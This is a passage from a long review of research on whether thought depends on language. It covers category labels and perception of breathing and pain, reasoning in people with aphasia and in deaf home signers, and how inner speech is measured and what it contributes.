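g = √[(pᵢⱼ × pⱼᵢ) / (pᵢᵢ × pⱼⱼ)]

Here pᵢⱼ is how often people gave load i the label of load j, and pᵢᵢ is how often they labelled load i correctly. The table shows the calculation for two pairs, using invented numbers.

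| | A2 and A3 (same category) | A4 and B1 (different categories) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower load labelled correctly | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Higher load labelled correctly | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Lower load given the higher load's label | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Higher load given the lower load's label | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| g | 0.5 | 0.2 |

For A2 and A3, the confusions multiply to 0.05 and the correct answers to 0.20. Dividing gives 0.25, and the square root is 0.5. For A4 and B1, the products are 0.01 and 0.25, which give 0.04 and then 0.2. A value of 0 means people never confused the loads in at least one direction, and 1 means they confused them about as often as they labelled them correctly. The formula also allows for people who favour a particular label. Someone who types "A3" too often confuses A2 with A3 more often, but also labels A3 correctly more often, and the two effects tend to cancel.

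Petersen and colleagues found more confusion within categories than across the boundary. This is evidence about decisions, but it does not establish a change in perception. A man who could feel the difference between all eight loads equally well, but had memorised only the letter for each and guessed the number, would produce the same pattern. He would use all four labels equally often within a category, so g would be 1, and would never be wrong across the boundary, so g would be 0. The difference would come entirely from what he had memorised. The experiment also had no group that learned the loads as 1 to 8, so it can't show how much confusion people would have had without the categories.

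Zacharioudakis, Vlemincx and Van den Bergh, in *Categorical interoception and the role of threat*, tested whether the effect on ratings lasts when people no longer see which category a load belongs to. They analysed the results of 73 women, who learned which of eight loads were "low" and which "high". The women then categorised each load themselves and rated it. Neighbouring loads still seemed more alike within a category than across the boundary. But the women chose a category just before each rating, so the choice may have influenced the rating. Again, nobody did the task without categories.

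In part of this experiment, a painful electric shock sometimes followed loads from one category. When it followed low loads, the women's fear ratings for those loads became more alike. When it followed high loads, their intensity ratings for those loads became more alike. But the threat did not change how well they told low loads from high ones. Cormiea and Fischer likewise found that people's ratings of smells changed but their ability to sort them did not.

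### Heat and pain

The first such experiment on pain, *Painful decisions* (van der Meulen, Anton and Petersen, 2017), used six painful levels of heat, half a degree apart. One group learned them as A1 to A3 and B1 to B3, and the control group learned them as S1 to S6. As in the breathing study, both groups had labels and only the grouping differed.

People rated the heat while they knew the labels, and later tried to identify each level without them. Compared with the control group, the people with two categories gave more similar unpleasantness ratings within a category and more different ones across the boundary. This is evidence of assimilation within categories and accentuation between them. These people also confused levels more often within categories than between them, and were more confident about which category a level near the boundary belonged to.

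Vencatachellum's *Categorization Alters Perception* reports a version with 48 people and temperatures adjusted to each person's sensitivity. Each label appeared for three seconds, followed by six seconds of heat and then the ratings. The grouping again affected ratings of unpleasantness and the pattern of confusions. It had no significant overall effect on ratings of intensity, although people with two categories rated the three mildest levels as more alike. Confidence did not differ.

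The effects on unpleasantness and confusion appeared in both experiments, but the effect on confidence appeared in only one. The experiments are good evidence that grouping changes reports and decisions about pain. To test whether it also changes perception, an experimenter could apply two levels of heat without labels and ask which was hotter. If it does, people who learned A and B should be worse than the control group at telling A2 from A3, and better at telling A3 from B1. Identifying a level by its label is a similar test, but it also depends on remembering the labels.

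With pain, however, it is harder to separate the report from the experience. The 2020 definition describes pain as an unpleasant experience, so if grouping makes a given heat more unpleasant, the pain has changed, even if the person can tell the temperatures apart as well as before. But a rating alone can't show whether the heat felt more unpleasant or the person only rated it that way.

The question matters in practice because doctors routinely offer patients labels such as "mild pain" and "severe pain". Petersen and colleagues suggest asking patients how much their breathing has changed instead of whether they have symptoms, since the word "symptom" already categorizes the sensation. However, they tested only healthy people and warn against applying the results to patients who know a lot about their own illness.

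## Sorting and reasoning without language

In the experiments on added names, people who got no names could still use the rest of their language to think. Verbal interference occupies some of that language, but it may leave enough for the task. Researchers can also study whether adults use language to sort and reason by scanning the language network while healthy people do a task, or by testing people who have lost most of their language through brain damage.

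### What each method can show

In the left frontal lobe, the language network lies next to part of the multiple demand network, a group of areas on both sides of the brain that become more active during many kinds of difficult task. The border between the two runs in a slightly different place in each person, so averaging many people's scans can mix them up. Fedorenko's group therefore maps each person's language network separately, by having the person read sentences and lists of made-up words and finding the areas that respond more to the sentences. The researchers then measure those areas during another task. If people reason in words, the areas should respond more as the reasoning gets harder.

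A scan can show whether people use the language network for a task, but not whether they need it, which can be tested in patients who have lost language. Many studies have found that patients who have lost more language also reason worse, but this is weak evidence that reasoning depends on language. A stroke damages neighbouring areas together, so a large one in the left hemisphere will often harm both abilities even if they are independent. A single patient who has lost language and still reasons normally is much harder to explain if reasoning depends on language. Neuropsychologists call this a dissociation, and give one clear case more weight than many correlations.

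To show that a task can be done without language, a patient must have lost the part of language the task would need, and must do about as well as healthy people, not just better than guessing. Even then, the patient may have found a new way to do something that healthy people do in words, such as counting stairs, so brain scans help as well.

### Finding rules in lists of numbers

Kean and colleagues used both methods. They scanned 29 healthy adults, of whom 17 to 23 did each of three tasks:

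- **Finding a rule.** People saw a list of numbers turn into another list. For example, 5, 7 became 7, 5, 7, and 6, 8 became 8, 6, 8. They had to work out the rule (here, perhaps, copying the last number to the front) and apply it to a new list. After eight problems, a diagram showed them the rule and they only had to apply it.
- **Judging arguments.** An easy argument might run: if the cake contains cloves, it is brown; it contains cloves; so it is brown. A hard one would start from the same "if" and conclude that a cake that is not brown contains no cloves. Half of the arguments used made-up words.
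- **Comparing patterns.** People picked the odd one out of four geometric patterns. In the easy version they could do this at a glance.

The table shows how much more strongly the language network responded to the first condition in each row than to the second, as a percentage change in the scanner's signal.

| Comparison | Extra response | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentences against made-up words | 1.55 | below 0.0001 |
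| Finding a rule against applying it | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Hard arguments against easy ones | −0.04 | 0.71 |
| Hard patterns against easy ones | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Finding a rule did produce a small but reliable response in the network. But the effect was a sixth as large as that of reading sentences, and the network responded no more to rule-finding than to lists of made-up words.

The result for arguments is harder to interpret. The language network responded strongly to both easy and hard arguments because people had to read them. Subtracting one response from the other shows that the harder step takes no extra language. But language may still contribute to the step that both kinds share, which is understanding what an "if" statement implies.

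Other brain areas did respond to the reasoning. The multiple demand network was more active when people looked for rules or compared difficult patterns, but not when they judged difficult arguments. Those arguments engaged a separate set of frontal and parietal areas. Reasoning therefore seems to draw on several systems, and a result for one kind of reasoning may not hold for another.

The two patients, S.A. and G.S., were men aged 78 and 50 with extensive damage to the language areas of the left hemisphere. They scored at or near chance on several grammar tests. For example, they had great difficulty working out who splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin". They did the rule task on paper, with up to 14 problems for each rule, and the researchers counted a rule as solved after four correct answers in a row. They also took a standard test that involves choosing the pattern that completes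 a grid.

| Task | S.A. | G.S. |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules solved | 19 of 25 | 39 of 40 |
| Pattern problems solved | 25 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Pattern score compared with people of the same age | 2.3 standard deviations above average | 1.8 standard deviations above average |

Neither patient's performance on the rules differed significantly from that of 40 healthy people of similar age. The patients also understood the rules well enough to explain them. According to a news article by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, they used gestures or sketches, and G.S. drew a diagram of the rule "reverse the numbers".

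Kean and colleagues tested only two patients because they wanted people with profound aphasia, which is rare. Someone with milder aphasia might reason with whatever language was left. A more serious limitation is that the patients did not judge any arguments, because the arguments were in words. Completing a pattern requires some deduction to rule out wrong answers, but it also requires guessing a rule. So the evidence that people can reason without grammar is good for finding rules and weaker for pure deduction.

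### Arithmetic and other people's beliefs

Rosemary Varley, who worked on the study by Kean and colleagues, had tested similar patients two decades earlier. In *Agrammatic but numerate* (2005), Varley, Klessinger and colleagues studied three men with severe aphasia, one of them a former professor with advanced mathematical skills. The researchers chose arithmetic problems that depend on structure much as sentences do. Swapping the numbers in 59 − 13 changes the answer, just as swapping the nouns in "The man killed the lion" changes the meaning.

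The men did no better than guessing on sentences of this kind, but got 35 to 40 of 40 subtractions right. They also solved between 67% and 81% of problems with brackets, such as 36 ÷ (3 × 2). Very few of their errors came from ignoring the brackets and working from left to right, which would give 24 instead of 6. Two of the men almost never failed when asked for ever larger numbers below 2.

The men's ability to calculate did not seem to depend on number words either. The former professor could write the correct word for only 14% of the quantities he saw, but he always wrote the correct digit. Digits are conventional marks, though, so they count as labels. All three men calculated with very little grammar, and two of them also had trouble with number words, but they all used labels.

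Other patients have passed tests of reasoning about beliefs. Suppose the woman puts her cloves in the left-hand cupboard and goes out, and her friend moves them to the right-hand one. Someone who understands false belief will expect her to look on the left. In 2000 Varley and Michael Siegal reported that a man with severe loss of grammar could pass such a test after some training. In 2006 Ian Apperly and colleagues reported that another patient passed even a test of what one person thinks another believes.

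These cases seem to count against Bermúdez's claim that one can think about a thought only by using a sentence that expresses it. The patients could hardly use sentences but still seemed to think about what other people thought. He could reply that they kept enough language to do this, since they had to understand the instructions. That is possible, but it is hard to see how someone who cannot follow a simple sentence could use sentences to keep track of what one person believes about another's beliefs.

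### Do the patients have too many words left?

Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, reached a different conclusion from much larger groups. They gave a card-sorting task to 81 people who had had a stroke in the left hemisphere, 46 of whom had aphasia. In this task, the examiner says only whether each choice is right or wrong, and changes the sorting rule from time to time without warning. People with aphasia completed an average of 2.6 of the 6 rules, compared with 4.4 for the others. The people with the poorest understanding of speech had the most difficulty with the task.

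In a partly separate analysis of 60 patients, Baldo and colleagues compared two picture tasks. Patients with aphasia scored 35% at arranging pictures into a story, compared with 61% for patients without aphasia. The scores were 49% and 69% for spotting what was missing from a picture, which takes less reasoning. After the researchers adjusted for age, education and the size of the brain damage, only the difference on the story task was statistically significant.

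The contrast is not very clean, because people with aphasia did worse on both tasks. Compared with healthy people of their own age, 19% were severely impaired at spotting the missing part and 14% at ordering the story. They also had over four times as much brain damage on average, and statistically adjusting for the amount of damage does not account for its location.

Baldo and colleagues have a better argument about the choice of patients. They point out that the well-known patients who reason despite aphasia have mostly lost grammar but still understand many single words. People with Wernicke's aphasia, who speak fluently but make little sense and understand little, are a harder test of whether reasoning needs language. In the card-sorting study, none of the seven patients with the worst understanding got through more than one rule.

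The objection seems to apply to S.A., whose initials, age and illness match those of one of the men Varley tested in 2005. That man could not name any of 60 pictures aloud, but he wrote the names of 24 and matched 60 of 66 spoken words to the right pictures. If S.A. is that man, his results are strong evidence that people can reason without grammar, but weaker evidence that they can reason without words, because he might have used the single words he still understood.

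The scans partly fill this gap. The language network responds to single words as well as to sentences, so it should have responded clearly if healthy people had been using words to find the rules. Nobody has yet reported a patient who has lost the meanings of most words and still solves such problems. Such a patient would be hard to find and test, because damage that extensive often affects more than language, and the researcher would have to explain the task without words.

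Baldo and colleagues think that language helps reasoning, probably because people silently talk themselves through problems, but they do not claim that it is essential. Kean and colleagues accept that language can help people store intermediate results, so the two groups disagree mainly about how much language helps.

### Sorting with almost no names

Words might matter more for categories such as yellow things, which may share only their colour, than for categories such as animals, which have much in common. Lupyan, who proposed the label-feedback hypothesis, suggested that a word such as "yellow" helps people keep one feature in mind and ignore the rest. In 2013 he and Daniel Mirman reported that people with aphasia were worse than healthy people at picking out members of a category. The difference was greatest for categories based on one or a few features, particularly among patients who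 were poor at naming.

Benn, Ivanova and colleagues (2023), in *The language network is not engaged in object categorization*, repeated the test with 11 people with aphasia. Each saw 20 pictures at a time and clicked on those that fitted a description, such as "objects that hold water". The patients were right 95% of the time on both kinds of category, so they had no special trouble with those based on one feature. Nine healthy older people were right 97% of the time.

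Some of these patients could name things fairly well, so Benn and colleagues then recruited five people who could name almost nothing and showed them the pictures one at a time to reduce the task's other demands.

| Person | Pictures named, out of 60 | Categories with many shared features | Categories with one or a few |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | 5 | 88% | 82% |
| A2 | 9 | 77% | 79% |
| A3 | 11 | 91% | 88% |
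| A4 | 1 | 96% | 95% |
| A5 | 4 | 96% | 91% |
| 15 healthy adults | 41 to 59 | 98% | 98% |

As a group, the five patients did slightly worse on categories based on one feature, as Lupyan and Mirman would expect. But A4, who could name only one picture, sorted almost as well as the healthy adults on both kinds. Benn and colleagues also count A5 as a dissociation, because his scores did not differ significantly from those of people without aphasia. However, his score dropped five points between the two kinds, nearly as much as A1's, so A4 is the clearer case.

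The name of each category stayed on the screen during the task, and the researchers read it aloud because the patients had trouble reading. A4 must have understood "things that are yellow" to do the task. His performance shows that a person can sort a lemon with other yellow things without being able to produce the word "lemon", but not that a person can sort without any label for the category. RDS came closer to doing that when he sorted colours. Benn and colleagues suggest replacing the category names with a few examples of each category.

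The researchers also scanned 14 healthy adults doing the same task. The language network responded about as weakly as it did to made-up words, and equally to both kinds of category. The multiple demand network responded more, and slightly more to categories based on one feature. This suggests why patients who have trouble naming things may also have trouble sorting them. Both tasks need attention and control, and a stroke that impairs language can easily damage neighbouring areas too. But the healthy adults were right about 95% of the time, so people might still use words when sorting is harder.

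### Chelsea

All these patients had used language for decades before they lost it. Ivanova, in *Can we think without language?*, points out that some abilities that survive the loss might have relied on language in childhood, so researchers also study people who never had much language.

Baldo and colleagues describe one such woman, whom they call Chelsea. She was born with severe to profound hearing loss in a rural area with few resources, and nobody treated it. Her family loved and included her, and she did household chores and looked after younger children. She communicated by pointing, gesturing and miming, and her family said they had no system of home-made signs. At 32 she received hearing aids and began to learn English and signs. She learned many words but very little grammar, and said things like "They are buy the grapes".

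Between the ages of 32 and 41, Chelsea took the same tests several times. She was average or better at spotting what was missing from a picture, copying designs with blocks and doing jigsaw puzzles. She did badly every time at arranging pictures to tell a story. On a test of incomplete patterns, she solved all the problems that only required matching a visual texture, but just 20% of those that required working out how the parts were related. Her score on this test was never above the 9th percentile for her age. Her parents and two sisters scored in the normal range on a harder version.

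Chelsea had also never been to school, which might explain her scores just as well as her lack of language does. Baldo and colleagues reply that a lack of schooling should have lowered her scores on all the tests. This is unconvincing because children who grow up without school may still do jigsaws and handle blocks but have less practice with abstract puzzles. Her parents, who had six and nine years of schooling, are a better comparison, but they still had much more schooling than she did.

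### Adults with home-made signs

Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues dealt with schooling more directly in *Number without a language model*. They studied four deaf adults in Nicaragua, aged 20 to 29, who had never learned Spanish or a sign language. Each communicated with family and friends in "homesign", gestures they had developed themselves. They had jobs, handled money and could tell, for instance, whether nine 10-unit coins were worth more than a 100-unit note. None had attended school regularly. The researchers compared them with four unschooled hearing Nicaraguans and two deaf people fluent in American Sign Language.

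The home signers always held up the right number of fingers for sets of one, two or three things. For larger sets they were usually close but exactly right only 44% of the time, even with no time limit. Both comparison groups did much better when they had time to count. When the picture appeared too briefly for counting, the hearing group did about as badly as the home signers, with 34% right against 31%. So the gap between the groups seems to have come from counting more than from any general skill with quantities.

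The home signers might only have had trouble reporting the number, so the researchers also asked them to make a set that matched another set. For sets larger than three, the home signers were right 33% of the time, compared with 91% for the hearing group and 94% for the American signers. The home signers could have lined up the two sets when both were in view, but they did not.

The home signers did better on another test. The researcher put some objects in a box, held up that number of fingers, and then stirred the objects, took one away, doubled them or left them alone. When the number of objects had not changed, the home signers held up the same number of fingers again on 97% of trials. When it had changed, they always gave a different number, and the change was nearly always in the right direction. They therefore understood that a set has an exact size, which changes when something is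 added or removed, but they could not reliably work out what that size was.

Coppola, Spaepen and Goldin-Meadow (2013) explain the results by two ways of representing number that people share with other animals. One tracks up to three things exactly, and the other represents larger quantities approximately. Children seem to start with the same abilities. According to Hyde (2017), children who have not yet learned to count in words can tell larger sets apart only approximately and cannot reliably produce a given number of objects.

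Researchers had already found similar limits among the Pirahã and Mundurukú of Brazil, whose languages lack words for large exact numbers. But those societies might have little use for exact numbers, which would explain the limits just as well. The home signers lived among people who count all the time, so that cannot explain their difficulty. The experiments did not show which part of language the home signers were missing. Discover reports that Spaepen suspects it was the memorised list of number words, which children learn to recite before they know exactly what "four" means.

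If she is right, the home signers were missing something more specific than language, and it may not need to be spoken. They had gestures for quantities, which were labels of a sort, but they had no fixed series of labels to go through one by one while pointing at things. This supports the claim that some concepts require labels, but only for large exact numbers. Four people is a small sample, although the gap between 33% and 91% is too large to be explained by the choice of participants alone.

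*Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* concludes that home signers in Nicaragua, adults who grew up with no accessible language, did not learn to understand false beliefs just by watching other people. They were sociable and showed none of the social difficulties seen in autism. Chelsea, too, could point to a picture of what she saw but not to one of what the examiner saw from another side. She may have misunderstood the request, which is a risk in any such test of someone with little language.

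### Infants and toddlers

Researchers have looked for reasoning by exclusion in children who cannot yet talk. If a toy is under one of two cups and the first cup is empty, the toy must be under the second. Nicolò Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues argued in 2018 that infants can already reason this way. If so, infants have something like the logical use of "or" without the word, which Bermúdez thought impossible.

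Kean and colleagues point out that one 2016 study found that children failed at simple reasoning of this kind as late as two and a half, and another found that they failed at more complex versions at later ages. The obvious test, with two cups, is also too easy to pass, because a child who reaches for the second cup may only be avoiding the empty one. A better test uses two pairs of cups, with a toy hidden in each pair. A child who sees that one cup is empty should choose its partner, which must hold a toy, over the other two, which only might. A child who is merely avoiding the empty cup would choose any of the other three.

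The toddlers' failures might mean that children need a certain amount of language to learn to reason by exclusion, or that the tests are too hard for toddlers' memory and self-control, which develop slowly. If the infant results are right, they make the second explanation more likely. Two-year-olds have more language than infants, so a lack of language could not explain why they fail where infants succeed. But infants show their reasoning only by where and how long they look, and looking longer at an unexpected event may take less reasoning than working out where a toy must be.

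### Use in adults and acquisition in childhood

The evidence is fairly clear that adults who once had language can find rules, calculate and probably reason about other people's beliefs with very little grammar. The language network also shows little activity while healthy people find rules or sort pictures. These findings rule out the view that all thought consists of sentences in a public language. Silent words may still help with some tasks, and patients who have lost the meanings of words may be worse off than S.A. and G.S.

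There is less evidence on acquisition, and it points partly the other way. S.A. and Chelsea both understood many single words but had very little grammar when tested. He scored far above average for his age on a test of patterns, while she scored near the bottom on a similar one. The amount of language each had at the time cannot explain the difference. He had spoken normally until middle age and had been to school, whereas she had done neither.

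S.A.'s advantage may come from having language in childhood, but the comparison had only one person on each side, and schooling could also explain it. Only the number experiments come close to separating language from schooling, because the hearing adults had not been to school either and could still count. People therefore probably need a learned series of labels for large exact numbers. Whether logical reasoning needs language is an open question, and the best reason to doubt that language has to come first is that infants seem to reason by exclusion.

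## Inner speech: how it is measured and what it contributes

The woman at the cupboard may silently say "that Christmas smell" while she thinks, and verbal interference does not reliably stop her. Nobody else can hear inner speech, so to find out how often it happens, researchers have to rely on what people say about their own minds or on indirect signs.

### Questionnaires

The easiest way to measure inner speech is to ask people about it. In the Internal Representations Questionnaire, people rate how well various statements describe them, for example that they think about problems by holding a conversation with themselves.

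Such answers sum up years of experience that few people have kept track of. In BBC Science Focus' *What your life would be like without an inner voice*, Fernyhough says that people tend to describe the mind they think they have, or would like to have. They also have little to compare themselves with. Jesse Koski, a Finnish man who says he has no words in his mind, told the magazine he had assumed that films voiced a character's thoughts only for effect. A questionnaire like this one also measures how often people use inner speech, not whether they can.

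### Random beeps

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt asks about particular moments instead. His subjects carry a beeper that sounds at random, and they note what was in their mind when each beep began. An interviewer questions them about each moment within 24 hours. A typical subject describes about six moments a day over several days. *Inner speech deficits in people with aphasia* (Langland-Hassan, Faries and colleagues, 2015) cites 20% as the average share of moments that include inner speech.

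Hurlburt and Akhter (2008), in *Unsymbolized thinking*, describe unsymbolized thoughts, which are at least as common. These are definite thoughts that a person experiences without words, images or any other symbols. Abigail, one of their subjects, was wondering whether her friend Julio would collect her in his car or his pickup truck, but she had no words in mind and no picture of either vehicle. Hurlburt and Akhter say that such thoughts occur in roughly a quarter of waking moments. They usually arrive all at once, whereas a silent sentence unfolds word by word. Another subject, Dorothy, had two at the same time, one about dragging her feet and one about her dirty clothes.

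Many people, including researchers who study consciousness, believe thinking without words or pictures is impossible. Hurlburt and Akhter respond by describing an interview with Evelyn, who had been watching an advertisement for an internet provider and wondering whether that provider was cheaper than another. She described the thought four times in slightly different words but with the same meaning, whereas people describing inner speech soon become confident about the exact words. The interviewer gave her several chances to say that she had thought in words or pictures. She stood by her answer that she had not, though she seemed uncomfortable with it, so she was probably not saying what she thought the interviewer wanted to hear.

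This makes it unlikely that Evelyn invented the report, but she could still be mistaken. People generally forget the wording of a sentence sooner than its meaning, so someone who had just said a sentence silently might remember only the thought. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2013), in *More than one voice*, welcomed the detail the beeper method provides but argued that researchers also need other methods.

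Hurlburt and Akhter claim only to describe experience, and take no position on whether words were present in Abigail's mind outside her awareness. A thought in Mentalese would also seem wordless to the person having it, and so might a very compressed form of inner speech. The beeper studies are therefore fairly good evidence that much thinking does not *seem* to be in words, but weaker evidence that it happens without words.

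### Silent rhymes

A rhyme test has right and wrong answers, so it does not depend on how people describe their minds. Participants see two pictures, such as a box and a pair of socks, and judge without speaking whether the names rhyme. The spellings of "box" and "socks" don't show that the words rhyme, so participants presumably say the names silently and compare the sounds.

Langland-Hassan and colleagues gave 40 such pairs to 11 people with aphasia and 12 healthy people. The healthy people were right 91% of the time and the patients 54%, which is close to guessing. Yet the patients were right 87% of the time when a researcher spoke two words aloud and asked whether they rhymed. Many could also name pictures reasonably well. One woman named 51 of 60 objects aloud but silently judged only 17 of the 40 pairs correctly.

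Perhaps these patients could say a word aloud more easily than silently. But the silent test also requires holding two names in mind to compare them, and sometimes trying a second name, since someone who thinks "package" on seeing the box will not find the rhyme. So a patient might fail despite having inner speech. Someone without inner speech could also pass some trials by guessing.

The choice of test matters too. Langland-Hassan and colleagues describe an earlier study in which patients judged written words, so they did not have to find the names themselves. The patients answered correctly about 80% of the time, and some did better silently than aloud.

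### Decoding from the brain

In principle, a brain recording could detect silent words without asking people to report them. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, studied four people who had lost intelligible speech through motor neurone disease or a stroke. Surgeons had implanted electrodes in their motor cortex, which controls movement, including speech. When participants said a word silently, the activity there resembled a weaker version of the activity when they tried to say it aloud.

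Three participants then silently said sentences that the researchers showed them, while a computer decoded the words. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the computer got 14% to 33% of the words wrong. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, tested on two participants, it got 26% to 54% wrong.

These participants had been told to speak silently. To look for unprompted inner speech, Kunz and colleagues had one participant remember a sequence of three arrows and then move a joystick in those directions. The researchers could partly work out the sequence from activity in a speech area before the participant moved. They could not do so with a single arrow, or when a line drawing showed the same movements, so the signal did not come from planning to move the hand. It was also stronger when they asked the participant to remember the arrows in words rather than visually. The participant had probably been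 silently saying something like "up, right, up". A second participant showed a weaker version of the effect.

Two participants also counted coloured shapes on a screen, and the numbers the computer decoded tended to rise as they counted. But when the researchers asked people to think freely, for instance about a favourite film quotation, the output was mostly gibberish. The computer could produce only words, so the gibberish might mean that it had decoded silent words badly or that the person had not been thinking in words.

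Better decoding alone would not settle this, because a decoder first has to learn from examples. Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain (2026), in *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, point out that nobody can record brain activity alongside an accurate transcript of a person's spontaneous inner speech. Producing the transcript would require the mind-reading device researchers are trying to build. They can tell people what to say silently, but they can't check that people do it, and the recording may contain traces of the instruction.

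Spontaneous inner speech may also differ from inner speech on request. According to *The multifaceted nature of inner speech* (2025), a review that identified 83 studies, inner speech during a task activates the left frontal lobe more strongly, while spontaneous inner speech engages a brain area that processes sound.

Inner speech is much harder to decode from recordings made outside the skull. In *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches*, Csaky (2023) collected many recordings of inner speech from a few people, but mostly failed to decode them. Marquardt and colleagues had more success with silent reading, where they knew which word was on the screen, but people may not say a word to themselves when they read it silently.

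### People who report little inner speech

If inner speech does some work in thinking, people who have less of it should do worse at some tasks. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) tested this with the Internal Representations Questionnaire. From 1,037 people who had already filled it in, they recruited 47 with high scores for inner speech and 46 with low scores. Everyone did four tasks online:

- **Memory.** They saw five words one at a time and typed them in order.
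- **Rhymes.** They judged whether the names of two pictures rhymed.
- **Switching.** They alternately added 3 to a number and subtracted 3 from the next. In some blocks a symbol or colour showed which to do, and in one block they had to remember.
- **Same or different.** They judged whether two silhouettes of cats or dogs were identical.

The table gives the main scores. The words in the memory task were either unlike one another, similar in spelling ("rough", "cough") or similar in sound ("bought", "caught").

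| Measure | More inner speech | Less inner speech |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unlike words recalled in place, out of 5 | 4.19 | 3.69 |
| Words with similar spelling | 3.72 | 3.52 |
| Words with similar sound | 3.43 | 3.02 |
| Correct on rhymes with similar spelling | 92% | 84% |
| Correct on rhymes with different spelling | 84% | 78% |
| Correct on pairs that do not rhyme | 98% | 96% |
| Correct when switching without a cue | 95% | 93% |

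People who reported less inner speech remembered fewer words and judged rhymes less accurately, and both differences were statistically significant. They were not significantly slower at judging rhymes (p = 0.42), although they took about a tenth of a second longer on average and some accounts describe them as slower.

The groups did not differ significantly in speed or accuracy when switching between tasks. Some people with little inner speech may have kept track in other ways. Nedergaard told the University of Copenhagen (2024) that some tapped a different finger for each kind of task. The groups did not differ on the silhouettes either. Both took longer to see that two different cats were different than to see that a cat differed from a dog, and the delay was about as long in both groups.

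The result for silhouettes suggests that the category effect does not depend on habitually saying "cat" to oneself. It doesn't refute the label-feedback hypothesis, because under that hypothesis a word can come to mind without the person saying it. The study could reliably detect only medium or large differences between the groups, so smaller ones may exist.

The gap in memory and rhyming disappeared among people in both groups who had talked aloud during the tasks. This suggests that the words themselves helped, whether people said them silently or aloud. But people chose whether to talk, so an experiment that told half of them to talk aloud would be more convincing.

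### Does anyone have none?

Nedergaard and Lupyan proposed the term "anendophasia" for a lack of inner speech. They argue that people who report it are not making it up, because their answers are consistent and correlate with measurable differences in performance. In *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, Lind (2025) accepts that the study is original but concludes that it provides no compelling evidence that anyone lacks inner speech altogether.

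Lind is right about what the data can establish. Nedergaard and Lupyan themselves say that many people in the low group reported some inner speech, and they recommend testing people who report none. The rhyme scores support the same conclusion. If silent rhyming requires inner speech and the low group had none, those who kept quiet should have been guessing, as the patients with aphasia seemed to be, but the group scored too high for that. Either most of these people had some inner speech, or there is another way to judge rhymes.

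People who report no inner speech may also have it without noticing, or mistake it for something else. Mount Royal University's *Do we all have a 'little voice' in our head?* raises this possibility and notes that such people are very rare in beeper studies. But failing to notice inner speech would not alone explain the low group's results, because if those people said words to themselves as often as anyone else, they should have remembered as many. Carelessness would not explain the results well either, since it would probably have lowered their scores on all four tasks. The questionnaire therefore seems to detect a real difference in how much people use inner speech, even if it cannot identify anyone who uses none.

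Nedergaard and Lupyan do not appear to have published a reply to Lind. Nedergaard told BBC Science Focus that the low group included both people who said they never had inner speech and people who said they rarely did, and that more research is needed to find out how common a complete lack is. Fernyhough objected in the same article that the new term might suggest a condition in need of treatment.

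Hurlburt, whose beeper studies both sides had cited, joined the dispute in 2026 with *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example*. He argues that anendophasia is a kind of experience and not a "construct", psychologists' word for an abstract quantity, such as intelligence, that they infer from test scores. Researchers judge the test of a construct by its validity, meaning whether it measures what it should, but Hurlburt thinks they should judge the description of an experience by its fidelity, meaning how faithfully it captures that experience. If he is right, neither a questionnaire nor a rhyme test could show that a person has no inner speech. Researchers would have to interview that person carefully about many moments, and they could still miss a few silent words.

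### Self-control after a stroke

Psychologists have long suspected that people use inner speech to control their own behaviour. Healthy people who alternate between adding and subtracting do worse if they have to repeat syllables while doing it. Repeating syllables doesn't have this effect if a symbol shows them which operation comes next, so apparently they had been using words to remind themselves.

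Langland-Hassan and colleagues tested 11 patients, nearly all of whom scored close to chance when asked to rhyme silently. The patients also took a standard test of executive function, the abilities that keep behaviour directed at a goal, such as planning and switching between tasks. Five scored in the normal range, five were mildly impaired and one was moderately impaired. This suggests that people can stay on task without being able to rhyme silently, so inner speech is probably not the only way to keep track of a task. The patients' executive function scores did not correlate with their rhyming scores, but this means little because the rhyming scores were nearly all so low.

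In *Evidence from aphasia suggests a bidirectional relationship between inner speech and executive function*, Fama, McCall and colleagues (2024) tested 59 people with aphasia. They measured whether people could silently find a word and whether they could also do something with its sound. Both measures were tentatively linked to most kinds of executive function, including switching between tasks and dealing with conflicting information, but not to response inhibition, the ability to hold back an automatic action.

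But many participants had good executive function despite poor inner speech, and many others had the reverse. Fama and colleagues conclude that neither strictly depends on the other, but that each probably supports the other. People can use silent words as reminders, and a hard test of inner speech takes attention and control. The location of the brain damage could also explain some of these links, as in the studies of reasoning after a stroke.

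Mount Royal University reports that patients who lose their inner voice after a stroke describe trouble with planning, memory and self-control. The stroke may also have damaged other abilities. These patients also lost their inner voice suddenly after always using it, whereas someone like Koski has had a lifetime to find substitutes.

### Inner signing

Inner speech need not involve sound. Deaf people who use a sign language can sign to themselves without moving their hands, and their mistakes in memory tests are evidence of this. In 1975 Ursula Bellugi, Edward Klima and Patricia Siple reported that hearing people who misremembered a word from a list often gave one that sounded similar, such as "boat" for "vote", while deaf signers gave words whose signs looked similar, such as "tea" for "vote".

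Margaret Wilson and Karen Emmorey showed in 1997 that this silent signing works much like silent speech. Deaf users of American Sign Language remembered lists of signs less well when the signs had similar handshapes, just as people in Nedergaard and Lupyan's study remembered fewer words when the words sounded alike. Signers also remembered less when they had to keep moving their hands, the equivalent of repeating syllables. The same year, Philip McGuire and colleagues scanned deaf people silently signing sentences and found activity in a part of the left frontal lobe that hearing people use for silent speech.

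Researchers who study only hearing people can wrongly assume that inner speech must involve sound. A questionnaire about an inner "voice" may miss a person who thinks in signs, and a rhyme test is no use for testing someone who has never heard a rhyme. An experimenter could instead ask whether the signs for two pictures have the same handshape.

### What silent words do

The best-supported claim is that inner speech helps people remember words for a few seconds and compare how they sound. It also seems to help them keep to a plan, although other reminders can also work. BBC Science Focus describes a 2023 study in which Nedergaard found that inner speech improved performance on boring or physically demanding tasks, perhaps because people used it to keep themselves going.

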